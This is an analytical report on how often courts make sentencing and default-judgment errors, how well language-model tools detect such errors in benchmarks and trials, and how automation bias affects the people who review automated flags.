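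Other errors go unnoticed. The Judicial Office's *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026) reports that court staff are often the first to spot an unlawful sentence, sometimes when the offender has appealed only against the conviction. In four earlier appeals, with case numbers from around 2006, the Court of Appeal found every sentence unlawful, and in some of them the defence lawyers had not raised the point. The court congratulated its staff and criticised the advocates.

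Appeals against conviction only could give a better estimate of how often sentences are unlawful. Those offenders weren't challenging their sentences, so the sentences should be closer to a random sample, although most would still come from serious, contested cases. The Judicial Office does not give a count for these appeals.

### What the Sentencing Code changed

The Law Commission concluded that the law's complexity was the main cause of the errors. The rules on sentencing procedure ran to more than 1,300 pages in over 65 Acts, and courts often had to apply older versions of them to older offences. In one case about prisoners' release dates, lawyers needed almost five hours to explain the relevant provisions to a High Court judge.

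The Commission's solution was a single Sentencing Code of about 450 pages, which Parliament enacted as the Sentencing Act 2020. Under what the Commission calls the "clean sweep", judges apply the current law to everyone convicted after the Code took effect, even for offences committed before then. The exceptions mainly ensure that nobody gets a harsher penalty than the law allowed at the time of the offence. The Code makes a rule-based check easier to build, because the rule table needs fewer old versions of the law. But it did not change the maximum sentences, so judges can still get them wrong.

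The Commission assumed in its cost estimates that unlawful sentences caused about 30% of sentence appeals and that the Code would reduce this to 10%, with a range of 5% to 15%. It used the same 30% for appeals from magistrates' courts, which Banks had not studied. The Commission expected the Code to save £31 million a year, about £28 million of it from shorter hearings rather than fewer errors.

Nobody appears to have repeated Banks's count since the Code took effect, and the Commission stated in its assessment that the policy "will not be reviewed." Before the Code, circuit judges, who sit in the Crown Court, told the Commission informally that they thought the 36% rate had not materially changed since 2012. In the year to September 2025, the Court of Appeal allowed 387 of the 722 sentence appeals it decided, or 54%, according to the Judicial Office. This figure combines unlawful sentences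 with those that were lawful but too long, so it can't show whether the Code has worked.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Hayden Walker* (2026) shows that even basic errors still happen. In May 2024 a part-time Crown Court judge gave Walker an extended sentence of seven years for inflicting grievous bodily harm, with four years in custody and three under supervision after release. The total may not exceed the maximum for the offence, which is five years. The prosecutor, who had joined the hearing by video link in the middle of another trial, didn't notice the error. Walker's new barrister did, but first proposed three years in custody and two under supervision, which would also have been unlawful because an extended sentence for someone with Walker's record requires at least four years in custody. In February 2026, more than 20 months after the original hearing, the Court of Appeal reduced the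 sentence to four years in custody and one under supervision.

Complexity may explain the barrister's mistake, but it explains the judge's less well. The judge needed only to add four and three and compare the total with the five-year maximum, a single number in an Act of 1861.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues sampled cases from the court's own files, so they were not limited to cases that someone had chosen to appeal. They began with 200 debt cases filed in 2023 and 2024, choosing half because the debt buyer had requested a default judgment and half because the court had granted one. After exclusions, 188 cases remained, all of which had ended in default judgment.

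A practising lawyer trained law students to check each file against seven legal requirements, using guidelines the team wrote with the court's judges and attorneys. Three students checked each case independently, and the team took the majority answer for each requirement. A file had about 55 pages, and a check took a student 14 minutes on average.

| What the defect should have led to | Share of the 188 cases | Approximate number |
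|---|---:|---:|
| No default judgment | 4% | 7 or 8 |
| A smaller judgment | 10% | 19 |
| A corrected complaint before judgment | 32% | 60 |

The rows don't add up to a total because a case can have more than one kind of defect. The first row covers expired claims, missing sworn declarations and missing evidence that the debt buyer owned the debt. Only seven or eight cases had these defects, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that it may wrongly grant more than a thousand of them. This estimate is plausible, but it assumes that other creditors' cases have about as many defects as debt buyers' cases.

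Of the seven requirements, the students disagreed most often about the one covering the date of last payment and the limitation period. Pairs of students agreed on it in 88% of cases before the team collected a third opinion. Even trained people with a checklist and plenty of time disagreed about roughly one file in eight, so the measured error rate depends partly on who reviews the files.

Most failures on this requirement probably occurred because the complaint left out the date of last payment or the evidence didn't support it, not because a deadline was missed. The team later used most of the files in a trial with law students, and the trial's 204 case reviews (some cases appear more than once) included 32 failures on this requirement. Only 11 of the 204 had any defect that should have barred judgment, such as a missed deadline, so at least 21 of the 32 must have failed because of a missing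 or unsupported date. A program that only counts days would have had no reliable date to count from in those cases.

The most revealing cases are those chosen because the debt buyer had requested a judgment, since the court could have rejected them. There were 92, although one sentence in the paper gives 96. Six had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 for failing a requirement in the audit. That leaves only one or two cases with such defects among the rest of the 188, a difference that could be due to chance.

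The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, during which they are supposed to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues estimated the time from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available. At that rate, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours a year. If the attorneys took as long as the students, they would need about 7,000 hours.

The Los Angeles court caught none of the six, so it has much less to lose from over-reliance than a judge who catches 95% of errors alone. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a court that normally catches a third of such defects could still miss six in a row. But software that flags half of the defects would reduce the number that even such a court misses, whether or not the attorneys kept looking for the others.

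### The same check in three courts

The illustrative check described earlier flags 90% of cases with an error and 5% of those without. The base rates in these two studies differ so much that the same check would seem excellent in one place and nearly useless in another.

| Cases | Base rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crown Court sentences (rough minimum) | 0.65% | 11% |
| Los Angeles debt judgments, barring defects only | 4% | 43% |
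| Court of Appeal sentence cases in 2012 | 36% | 91% |

A test on Court of Appeal cases would therefore tell a Crown Court judge very little about how many flags to believe.

### Prison records in the United States

Prison records could in principle give a much better base rate for excessive sentences, because they include people who never appealed. Noah Aron's *We Built an AI System to Find Unlawful Prison Sentences* describes an attempt to use them. Aron, who runs a court software company, built Justice Audit with Adam Danneman, the chief public defender of Jefferson County, Alabama. The system compares prison data with legal limits and flags cases for a lawyer to review.

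Aron's main example is a woman called Casey, who was serving 18 years for an offence with a ten-year maximum. She had spent more than six years in prison when the system flagged her case, and Danneman got her released. Another woman, Sharon, had received 30 years for theft. But Aron gives no surnames, case numbers or court orders, so these are one company's unconfirmed claims about its own product. Aron also doesn't report how many records the system checked, how many it flagged or how many flags were correct. So even if every story is true, we can't use them to estimate how often courts impose unlawful sentences or what share of the system's flags are correct.

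Alabama courts sometimes pass illegal sentences for the same class of offence as Casey's. In *Gregory Blane Laakkonen v. State*, Laakkonen appealed against a sentence of 24 months in a county jail, and the State conceded that he was entitled to relief. He challenged where he would serve the sentence and how the judge had structured it, so a search for unusually long terms would probably have missed the case.

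A separate dispute in Alabama concerns people who received lawful sentences but were allegedly held in prison too long. A 2015 state law directs the prisons to release eligible people to supervision a set number of months before their sentences end. The *Singleton Complaint* (2024) alleges that state agencies have held thousands of people past that date. That number is an allegation, not an audit result. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Singleton v. Hamm*, the plaintiffs argue that the agencies treat mandatory release as discretionary. If the plaintiffs are right, better date calculation wouldn't solve the problem, because the agencies would still believe they could refuse release after the date had passed.

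For detention before trial, inspectors at least give an official count of 43 custody time limit failures in nine months in England and Wales. Calculating the failure rate would also require the number of defendants in custody.

### Which errors a simple rule could catch

The Law Commission's summary doesn't sort Banks's 95 unlawful sentences by type, so we can't tell from it how many a table of limits would have caught, but individual cases give some idea. Catching the error in Walker's seven-year sentence required only an addition and a comparison. LCCSA's *R v CB : R v TB* (2012), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, describes a similar error. Two young offenders received a form of detention available only for offences with an adult maximum of at least 14 years, but their offences had lower maximums.

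Checking some simple rules requires information from outside the court. In LCCSA's *R v Mohammed Tariq Razzaq* (2012), a judge ordered a new sentence to start after an existing one. The order was unlawful because the date on which the government had to release the prisoner from the existing sentence had already passed. A program could instantly compare that date with the sentencing date if the prison service had sent the court the release date. This is case 1780, so it may well be one of Banks's 95.

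In Los Angeles, the errors in the 10% of cases that called for a smaller judgment can also mostly be found by comparing two amounts. The amount requested must not exceed the amount in the complaint, and ordinary code can check this once someone has found both figures in the file. Checking who owned the debt is harder because someone has to trace it from buyer to buyer and decide whether the documents prove each sale.

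Other errors depend on what the judge did before passing sentence. In *R v ANZ*, which the Judicial Office summarises, a judge ordered a man to pay £10,000 in compensation to his daughter, whom he had abused for years. The order was unlawful because the judge had not asked whether the man could afford it. Software could flag a compensation order when the file has no statement of the offender's finances, but a person or a language model would have to check whether the judge had asked about them in court.

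In *R v Bakhari Diabate*, the Court of Appeal considered a two-year prison sentence for unlawful wounding, well below the five-year maximum. Diabate had no lawyer and had never received a prison sentence before. A court can imprison such a defendant only under certain conditions, for example if they chose to go without a lawyer. A program could flag such cases using two database fields. But according to a commentary on CaseMine, a legal research site, Diabate first accepted the chance to find a lawyer, then gave it up because the judge threatened to hold him in custody. The database might record only that he declined the chance to find a lawyer.

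## Accuracy tests: how well software finds errors in judgments

A language model that reads the whole judgment might detect that a judge overlooked a confession or convicted someone of the wrong offence, which a check against a table of legal limits cannot do. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments. They took real judgments from a public court website, kept only single-defendant cases, and inserted errors into most of them. Each model had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error (charge, prison term or fine), and correct it.

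### Six kinds of planted error

The researchers planted six types of error. Their appendix gives an example of each.

| Type of error | Original judgment | Altered judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | Contract fraud | Fraud |
| Missing charge | Obstructing officials and dangerous driving | Dangerous driving only |
| Prison term outside legal limits | 1 year for selling false invoices | 6 years 2 months |
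| Sentencing factor ignored | 6 months for money laundering | 4 years 7 months |
| Fine outside a fixed range | 50,000 yuan | 9,077 yuan |
| Fine outside a proportional range | 160,000 yuan | 432,171 yuan |

The money launderer had surrendered voluntarily, which allows a lighter sentence. To insert this kind of error, the researchers raised the term to between 90% and 100% of the maximum and deleted any mention of the surrender from the judge's reasoning. The new sentence is very harsh but within the statutory range, so a rule-based check would pass it.

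Some of the alterations leave traces. The original fines were round numbers, so a model could flag 9,077 and 432,171 as odd without checking them against the limits. To remove a charge, the researchers copied in the reasoning and sentence from a similar case. In their example, the altered judgment mentions a revoked probation that appears nowhere in the facts. A model that flagged only this mismatch would get credit for detecting an error without identifying the missing charge.

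### What 92% accuracy means

Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model from September 2025, answered correctly for 92.0% of the judgments, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, for 86.4%. Two models specialised in law scored much lower, Farui-Plus at 48.1% and LawLLM-7B at 26.3%.

Accuracy combines sensitivity (s) and the false-alarm rate (f) in proportions that depend on the share of judgments with errors (b). Li and colleagues also give the macro-recall, which is the plain average of sensitivity and the share of correct judgments that the model passes:

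accuracy = bs + (1 − b)(1 − f)

macro-recall = (s + 1 − f) / 2.

Together with a third published score, macro-precision, these equations give a b of about 80%. Qwen3-Max had a macro-recall of 89.8%, so it must have flagged about 94% of the errors and 14% of the correct judgments. The same calculation gives the estimates below for the other models.

| Model | Date | Detection accuracy | Errors flagged (estimate) | False alarms (estimate) |
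|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2025 | 92.3% | 98% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | 92.0% | 94% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 86.4% | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 81.1% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 65.8% | 58% | 5% |
| Farui-Plus | In use Jan 2026 | 48.1% | 38% | 10% |
| LawLLM-7B | 2024 | 26.3% | 8% | 1% |

Because 80% of the judgments contained errors, a program that flagged every judgment would reach 80% accuracy. LawLLM-7B scored very low by marking almost every judgment as error-free. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest accuracy of all 14 models, but it raised about twice as many false alarms as Qwen3-Max.

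The ranking could change a lot in a court where most judgments are correct. The small Qwen3-8B misses far more errors than Qwen3-Max but raises about a third as many false alarms. If only 0.65% of judgments contained errors, which is a rough minimum for Crown Court sentences, about one in 24 of Qwen3-Max's flags would be correct.

### The comparison with people

Li and colleagues also gave 150 of the judgments to people. They report that on detecting errors, the people had a macro-F1 of 49.5 and Qwen3-Max had 48.5. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score for each class, here "error" and "no error", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A score near 50 is normally about as good as a coin toss. But the same people classified every error correctly, which would be very strange if they couldn't tell which judgments had errors.

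The likely explanation is that all 150 judgments contained errors. The "no error" class would then score zero, and even a perfect reviewer would have a macro-F1 of only 50. A person who flagged 147 of the 150 would have an F1 of 99 for the "error" class and a macro-F1 of 49.5, which is the published figure. Qwen3-Max's score corresponds to flagging about 141 of 150, or 94%, which matches its estimated sensitivity in the main test. The paper calls the sample random and does not report how many of its judgments contained errors, but a random draw from the whole set would have included about 30 correct judgments.

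The people missed about three errors and the model about nine, a difference that could be due to chance. The test included no correct judgments, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The paper calls the people "annotators", its word for the three graduate students who prepared the data, so they may have known which kinds of error to expect. Their 98% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a judge would catch in ordinary work.

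The people did clearly better at correcting errors, with a macro-F1 of 70.1 against 53.8.

### Corrections, fines and statute text

Nearly every model was much worse at correcting errors than at detecting them. In the main test, Qwen3-Max corrected 74.1% of errors and GPT-5.1 only 50.9%, less than the older GPT-4o's 61.9%. Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, which compares the model's answer with the original judge's, even though many prison terms may be lawful for the same offence. A model that replaced six years with a lawful 18 months could lose marks because the judge had chosen 12 months. Poor correction matters less to a court, since a judge who knows that a term is unlawful can choose a new one.

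Detection was weakest for fines, especially those calculated as a percentage or multiple of an amount. In the example with the 432,171-yuan fine, a bank employee gained 80,000 yuan from an illegal lending scheme and an accomplice collected 300,000. If the fine may be one to five times the offender's own gain, the court can fine the employee at most 400,000 yuan, so the fine is unlawful. But a model that added the two gains would calculate a limit of 1.9 million yuan and accept the fine. Ordinary code can do the multiplication, but a person or model must first choose the right amount.

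Adding the text of the law didn't help Qwen3-Max detect errors. Its accuracy was 94.6% when it received the facts, the flawed reasoning and the flawed judgment, and 92.8% when the researchers added the articles that the flawed judgment cited. Adding the relevant articles to a version of the input with the correct reasoning also lowered accuracy, from 97.1% to 95.8%.

However, these results probably apply only to charges. Qwen3-Max classified errors in this test with 96.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 49.2, the same pattern as in the human comparison, so the test seems to have covered only one category of error. When given the correct reasoning, the model restored the right answer 98% of the time, which is plausible for the name of a charge but not for the exact length of a prison term. Statute text should help most with limits on prison terms and fines, which were probably not in this test.

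### Real errors and untidy files

The facts in AR-BENCH average 381 Chinese characters and the judgments 88. Both are clean text, and the facts are the court's own findings, so a model cannot detect from them that a clerk recorded the wrong date. AR-BENCH has no cases with several defendants, where the software would also have to match each fact and sentence to the right person. The prompts also exclude procedural matters such as appeal deadlines.

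In *AppealCase*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 real Chinese civil cases rather than on planted errors. Each case had the original judgment and the appeal court's decision, and they chose the cases so that half ended in a reversal. The models had to predict whether the appeal court would reverse the judgment and whether the reason would be an error of fact or of law.

In the 5,481 cases without new information on appeal, the best of 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored an F1 of only 44.6, and GPT-4.1 scored 32.6. Training a version of Qwen3 on the data raised its score to 56.1. The scores are not directly comparable with those from AR-BENCH, because the models also had to predict the reason for the reversal. An appeal court may also change a judgment over a debatable point that no check of legal limits could settle. Still, the low scores suggest that 92% on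 planted errors is a poor guide to how many real ones a model would find.

The answer key for real documents may also be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests software that looks for false citations in legal briefs. The researchers examined apparent false alarms, found 17 real errors in the original briefs, such as a reference to volume 216 of a law report instead of 276, and corrected the key. Some of the 14% of unaltered judgments that Qwen3-Max flagged in AR-BENCH may also contain real mistakes by the judge, but most probably don't, unless Chinese courts make errors very often.

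### Unusual sentences

Researchers can also look for possible errors without knowing the correct sentences, by comparing the actual sentences with a model's predictions. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* analyzes 460,486 Chinese criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network to predict the prison term from the facts and the court's reasoning, then measured how far each prediction was from the actual sentence.

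For each charge they calculated a "heterogeneity index":

index = median difference between predicted and actual sentence / median actual sentence.

The difference counts as positive whether the sentence is too long or too short. For example, if the median sentence for a charge is 24 months and the median difference is six months, the index is 0.25. The index was highest for making or distributing obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds.

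A charge can have a high index even if courts rarely make legal errors with it, because the cases vary a lot or the model predicts them badly. Charges with short sentences can also get a high index from small differences. A typical difference of three months gives an index of 0.5 if the median sentence is six months, but only 0.05 if it is five years.

The model can also repeat a judge's mistake, because its input includes the court's reasoning. If a judge wrongly finds that an offender surrendered voluntarily and reduces the sentence, the model will use that finding and predict a short sentence too, so the software will have no deviation to flag.

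To check the method, legal experts analysed two cases that the researchers had selected as representative. Two selected cases can show that the method sometimes finds a questionable sentence, but not how often it raises false alarms, let alone how many errors it misses. The researchers also used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, on the misappropriation cases. As expected, confessions were associated with shorter sentences and larger sums with longer ones. But the result for using the money in a business was abnormal, and the researchers suggest this could be a source of deviations.

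Most differences between sentences probably have little to do with which judge heard the case. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"; 吴, 2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for five offences, including theft and robbery. The judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' average, but a few deviated clearly, some for several offences. Repeated deviation is better evidence of a problem with the judge than a single unusual sentence, but it doesn't show that any of the sentences was unlawful.

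*A Sentencing Normativity Prediction Method Based on Multi-Source Knowledge Aggregation* (Jing and Wang, 2026) describes a newer system that labels each sentence as much too light, reasonable or much too heavy. The system combines the criminal law with similar cases, which a language model helps to find. Both improved the predictions in Jing and Wang's tests, so legal text can help when designers build it into the system instead of only pasting it into a prompt. But the labels still concern severity, not whether the sentence is lawful.

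### Computing deadlines

Employment claims in Britain are a good test of deadline software. An employee usually has three months less one day to make a claim, and the clock pauses during conciliation. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) took six appeal judgments about late claims and removed the sentences that revealed the answer. One case involved two statutes, so there were seven tests.

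GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, counted the "less one day" correctly in all seven tests. But it got only three of six deadlines right, and correctly decided whether the claim was late in three of the seven tests. In two tests its working showed that the claim was late, yet it answered that the claim was in time. The same contradiction appeared in six of 21 answers across three sizes of GPT-5.4, and the reverse never did. A court using these answers would not be warned that the claim was late. The models had to give the verdict before the arithmetic, which may explain the contradictions. Designers could ask for the arithmetic first, or have ordinary code compare the dates.

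Zhyrko and colleagues also tested a system in which a language model extracts the dates and code does the calculation. With dates that people had checked, the code matched the tribunal in six of seven tests. The seventh judgment didn't give the conciliation dates.

With no human help, the results depended on whether the system linked each date to the right event. The researchers ran the seven tests with two models and two versions of the text, 28 runs in all. The system declined to answer in 14 runs. In the other 14, it gave the right verdict in 12 but the right number of days in only nine. In one run it mistook an internal grievance for the tribunal claim, but still reached the right verdict because the claim was so late.

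For a larger test, the researchers moved the starting date in each case a day at a time, up to 30 days either side of the point where the claim became late, which produced 427 versions. Using Gemma 4 E4B, a small 2026 model, the combined system was right in 90.2% of the versions that both methods answered, against 61.2% when the same model answered directly. But the combined system gave no answer for a third of all versions. If those count as wrong, it scored 60.4% and the direct method 64.6%.

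A court that sends unanswered cases to a clerk would probably prefer the combined system, because the clerk knows which ones to check. But the 90.2% is uncertain. The 427 versions come from only seven tests, and in one of those the system was right 41.5% of the time. The same code produced the answer key, so a mistake in its legal rules would not show up.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between counting days and applying the law in Chinese cases. GPT-5.4 calculated the number of days between two events correctly 98% of the time. Its accuracy in deciding whether an absolute deadline had extinguished a legal right was only 59%, or 69% if it reasoned at length before answering. On ordinary limitation periods, its F1 rose from 61 to 70 with extra reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, did better on both legal tasks without extra reasoning (77% accuracy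 and an F1 of 83) than with it (74% and 74). These tests used only 180 and 109 cases, so small differences between models may not mean much.

No model scored above 61% at naming the version of a law in force on a given date. In about 85% of the failures, the model named the right law but the wrong version. A table of rules with start and end dates is therefore safer than the model's memory for checking a sentence under a law that has just changed.

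### Calculating sentences

American federal courts use a long manual of guidelines to calculate an "offense level", a number that helps determine the recommended prison term. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to calculate it for 200 real cases. The best of four methods let the model look up sections of the manual, but it got the exact level in only 15.5% of cases. Its answers were off by three levels on average, which can change the recommended term by tens of months.

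Another method split the work into several specialised steps. Its average error was smaller, at 2.3 levels, but it got only 14.5% exactly right. In 35 of the 200 cases, the text of a criminal statute triggered the provider's content filter, and the model returned no answer. A court would need to fix this before using such software for serious crimes.

Soni and colleagues examined 25 of the wrong answers from the look-up method. In 16, the model started from the wrong guideline or combined the charges incorrectly. In five it missed a required element, such as a compulsory reduction, and in four it stopped before finishing. Extracting more facts would not necessarily prevent the first group of errors, because every later step can look sensible after a wrong start.

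The reference answers came from the parties' sentencing submissions, preferably the prosecution's, so some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But people checked that the documents supported each answer, so such disagreements probably don't explain most of the failures. Calculating an exact offense level is much harder than checking a sentence against a legal maximum. A model that fails this test could still have detected that Walker's seven-year sentence exceeded a five-year limit.

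Newer models may do better. The tests described here include none of the ten highest-ranked models in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), an October ranking on a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%, but Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was only 1.5 points behind. LegalBench doesn't test error detection, and models may have improved more on long calculations than on its tasks. A court would have to test each new model on the court's own files, since a newer model can be worse at a particular job, as GPT-5.1 was at correcting judgments.

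## Experiments on how people respond to automated flags

An accurate check can still do harm if its users stop looking for the errors it misses. To measure this, researchers have to give the software to only some reviewers, then compare the two groups' mistakes. Worledge and colleagues ran such a trial with the Default Assistant, the tool they built for debt cases in Los Angeles. Most of the other evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students, or from judges who used a different kind of software.

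### How the Default Assistant works

The assistant converts the papers in a case to text and stores each page separately. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model (GPT-4.1, from 2025) copies out the necessary quotations and tables from those pages. Ordinary code then looks for each quotation in the original papers, ignoring differences in spacing. It replaces the model's version with the exact text from the file and discards any quotation it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining quotations.

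This removes invented quotations before they can affect the answer. It doesn't help if the search misses the right page or the model picks the wrong date from it.

The assistant checks, among other things, whether the complaint states the date of the last payment. In an example from the paper, it recommends "Satisfied", explains that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022, and cites a sentence on page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can open that page with the sentence highlighted before making their own choice. The full requirement is met only if the complaint states the date, a sworn declaration supports it, and the creditor sued within four years of it.

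### The trial with law students

The trial was a single four-hour session with 66 law students. They first had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Everyone used the same on-screen checklist to review 12 cases, for up to 10 minutes each. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

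The results cover 204 case reviews in each group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each should have produced 792, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. For all seven, that is a drop from nearly six minutes to a little over four, which is about what the court's attorneys spend now. The students' confidence rose by only 2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

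Checking the payment date and limitation period was hardest for unaided students. Accuracy was 78% without the assistant and 88% with it. Precision, the share of rejections that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.57. The published rates are exact enough to calculate how many reviews they are based on.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Wrong rejections without | Wrong rejections with |
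|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment date and limitation period | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Other two requirements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

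The students with the assistant made 76 fewer mistakes than the other group, but 68 of the mistakes they avoided were wrong rejections. They caught only eight more defects, six of them by comparing the amount requested with the amount in the complaint. They also made five more wrong rejections on that requirement, so their accuracy on it hardly changed.

Fewer wrong rejections would help creditors with valid claims, but the Los Angeles court's problem is that it rejects too few requests. Students caught 8 of 11 defects that should have barred judgment altogether when they worked without the assistant, and 9 of 11 when they worked with it.

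The unaided students did surprisingly well compared with the court, which caught none of the six such defects in the audit. The students had more time and a checklist, which the court doesn't use as standard. A checklist may improve accuracy by itself, as Worledge and colleagues note, and a court could try one without buying AI.

The rule about unfinished requirements could also have affected the results. It counts students who run out of time as missing any defects in the requirements they didn't finish, but never as wrongly rejecting a claim there. The unaided students were slower, so the rule may have lowered the number of defects they were credited with catching. The effect was probably small, since they needed less than six minutes on average.

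### Over-reliance in the trial

The assistant alone got about 106 of the 1,428 requirements wrong, and the students who used it got 91 wrong. The difference could be chance. The assistant's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point when the researchers replaced defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender.

According to Worledge and colleagues, the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. If they caught more than half of the assistant's 106 mistakes, then at most 52 of the students' own 91 mistakes came from following the assistant. The other 39 or more came from overruling it when it was right, so ignoring good advice may have been almost as big a problem as accepting bad advice.

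Some of these mistakes may be doubtful cases on which the trained reviewers also disagreed. The paper doesn't separate defects that the assistant missed from valid claims that it wrongly flagged. So we don't know how often students caught a defect when no flag appeared (w in the condition for a useful check), which is the rate that matters most for deciding whether over-reliance does harm.

The students were new to the work and used the assistant for only one session. Court attorneys have reviewed hundreds of cases, which may help them notice a strange recommendation. But after months with a tool that is usually right, they may stop reading the quotations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, but reviewers would have less reason to keep checking its work.

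### Pilots and missed warnings

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch a map and several gauges, and press the right button in response to events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

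The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (an average of 2.44), while those without it missed 3% (0.18). Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, against 83.7 without it, because the aid was right about the other 88. This total weights every event equally, but a court might not accept one missed detention limit in exchange for catching five more clerical errors.

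In the terms used earlier, v was 97% for these students (the share of events they caught alone) and w was 59% (the share they still caught when the aid missed an event). With those values, an aid reduces missed events only if it announces more than about 93% of all events. This one announced 94%, barely above that threshold, and the comparison doesn't count its wrong instructions.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it missed some events. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, well below the true figure. They may have relied on it because the target kept them busy and checking the gauges took effort. This suggests that telling judges their software makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check.

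Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the experienced pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. In another experiment, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

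### Doctors and prescribing alerts

Medical software is closer to a court check because it compares a draft decision with rules and warns the person about to sign it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect or missing alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn them, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it, and most of those errors were serious.

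If mistakes were equally common in every task, software with these effects would have to be right in about 60% of tasks to do more good than harm. A check that most users would call reliable would be right more often than that. But the 60% figure treats all errors as equally serious, and it holds only if people react to rare failures as they did to the failures in the experiment.

Participants made more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was clear only in simple tasks with interruptions. Checking a date between hearings is such a task.

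*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. A good court check would build up such a record of reliability, because most sentences are lawful and a judge would see a long run of cases with no flag and no problem.

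*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

None of these experiments measures alert fatigue. The flight simulation contained only six wrong instructions and lasted little more than an hour, which is too short for someone to learn to click warnings away without reading them. A court could test for it by varying the false-alarm rate between groups of clerks for several months, then comparing how many correct flags each group dismisses.

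### Advice from language models

People still show automation bias when software explains its output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They gave participants difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and always let them decline to answer. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. People with access to the AI gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

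These experiments show how people behave when the AI is always wrong, so they are weak evidence about the overall value of a tool that is usually right. But they raise a problem for any check that depends on people admitting doubt. In the Los Angeles trial, students could mark a requirement only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". A court clerk who can't find a date should be able to record that, and the trial doesn't show whether the assistant would make clerks less likely to do so.

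Experts can also defer to software on questions with no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data and recommend a policy. The analysts worked with Claude Code (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the AI would favour. The analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

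The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the AI's. But 77% repeated the AI's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the AI at all.

A deviation alert could influence a judge in a similar way. A lawful sentence often has no single correct length, so a judge who sees that a draft sentence is six months above average may find reasons to shorten it and later think of those reasons as their own. This is only a guess about sentencing, because the experiment concerned data analysis.

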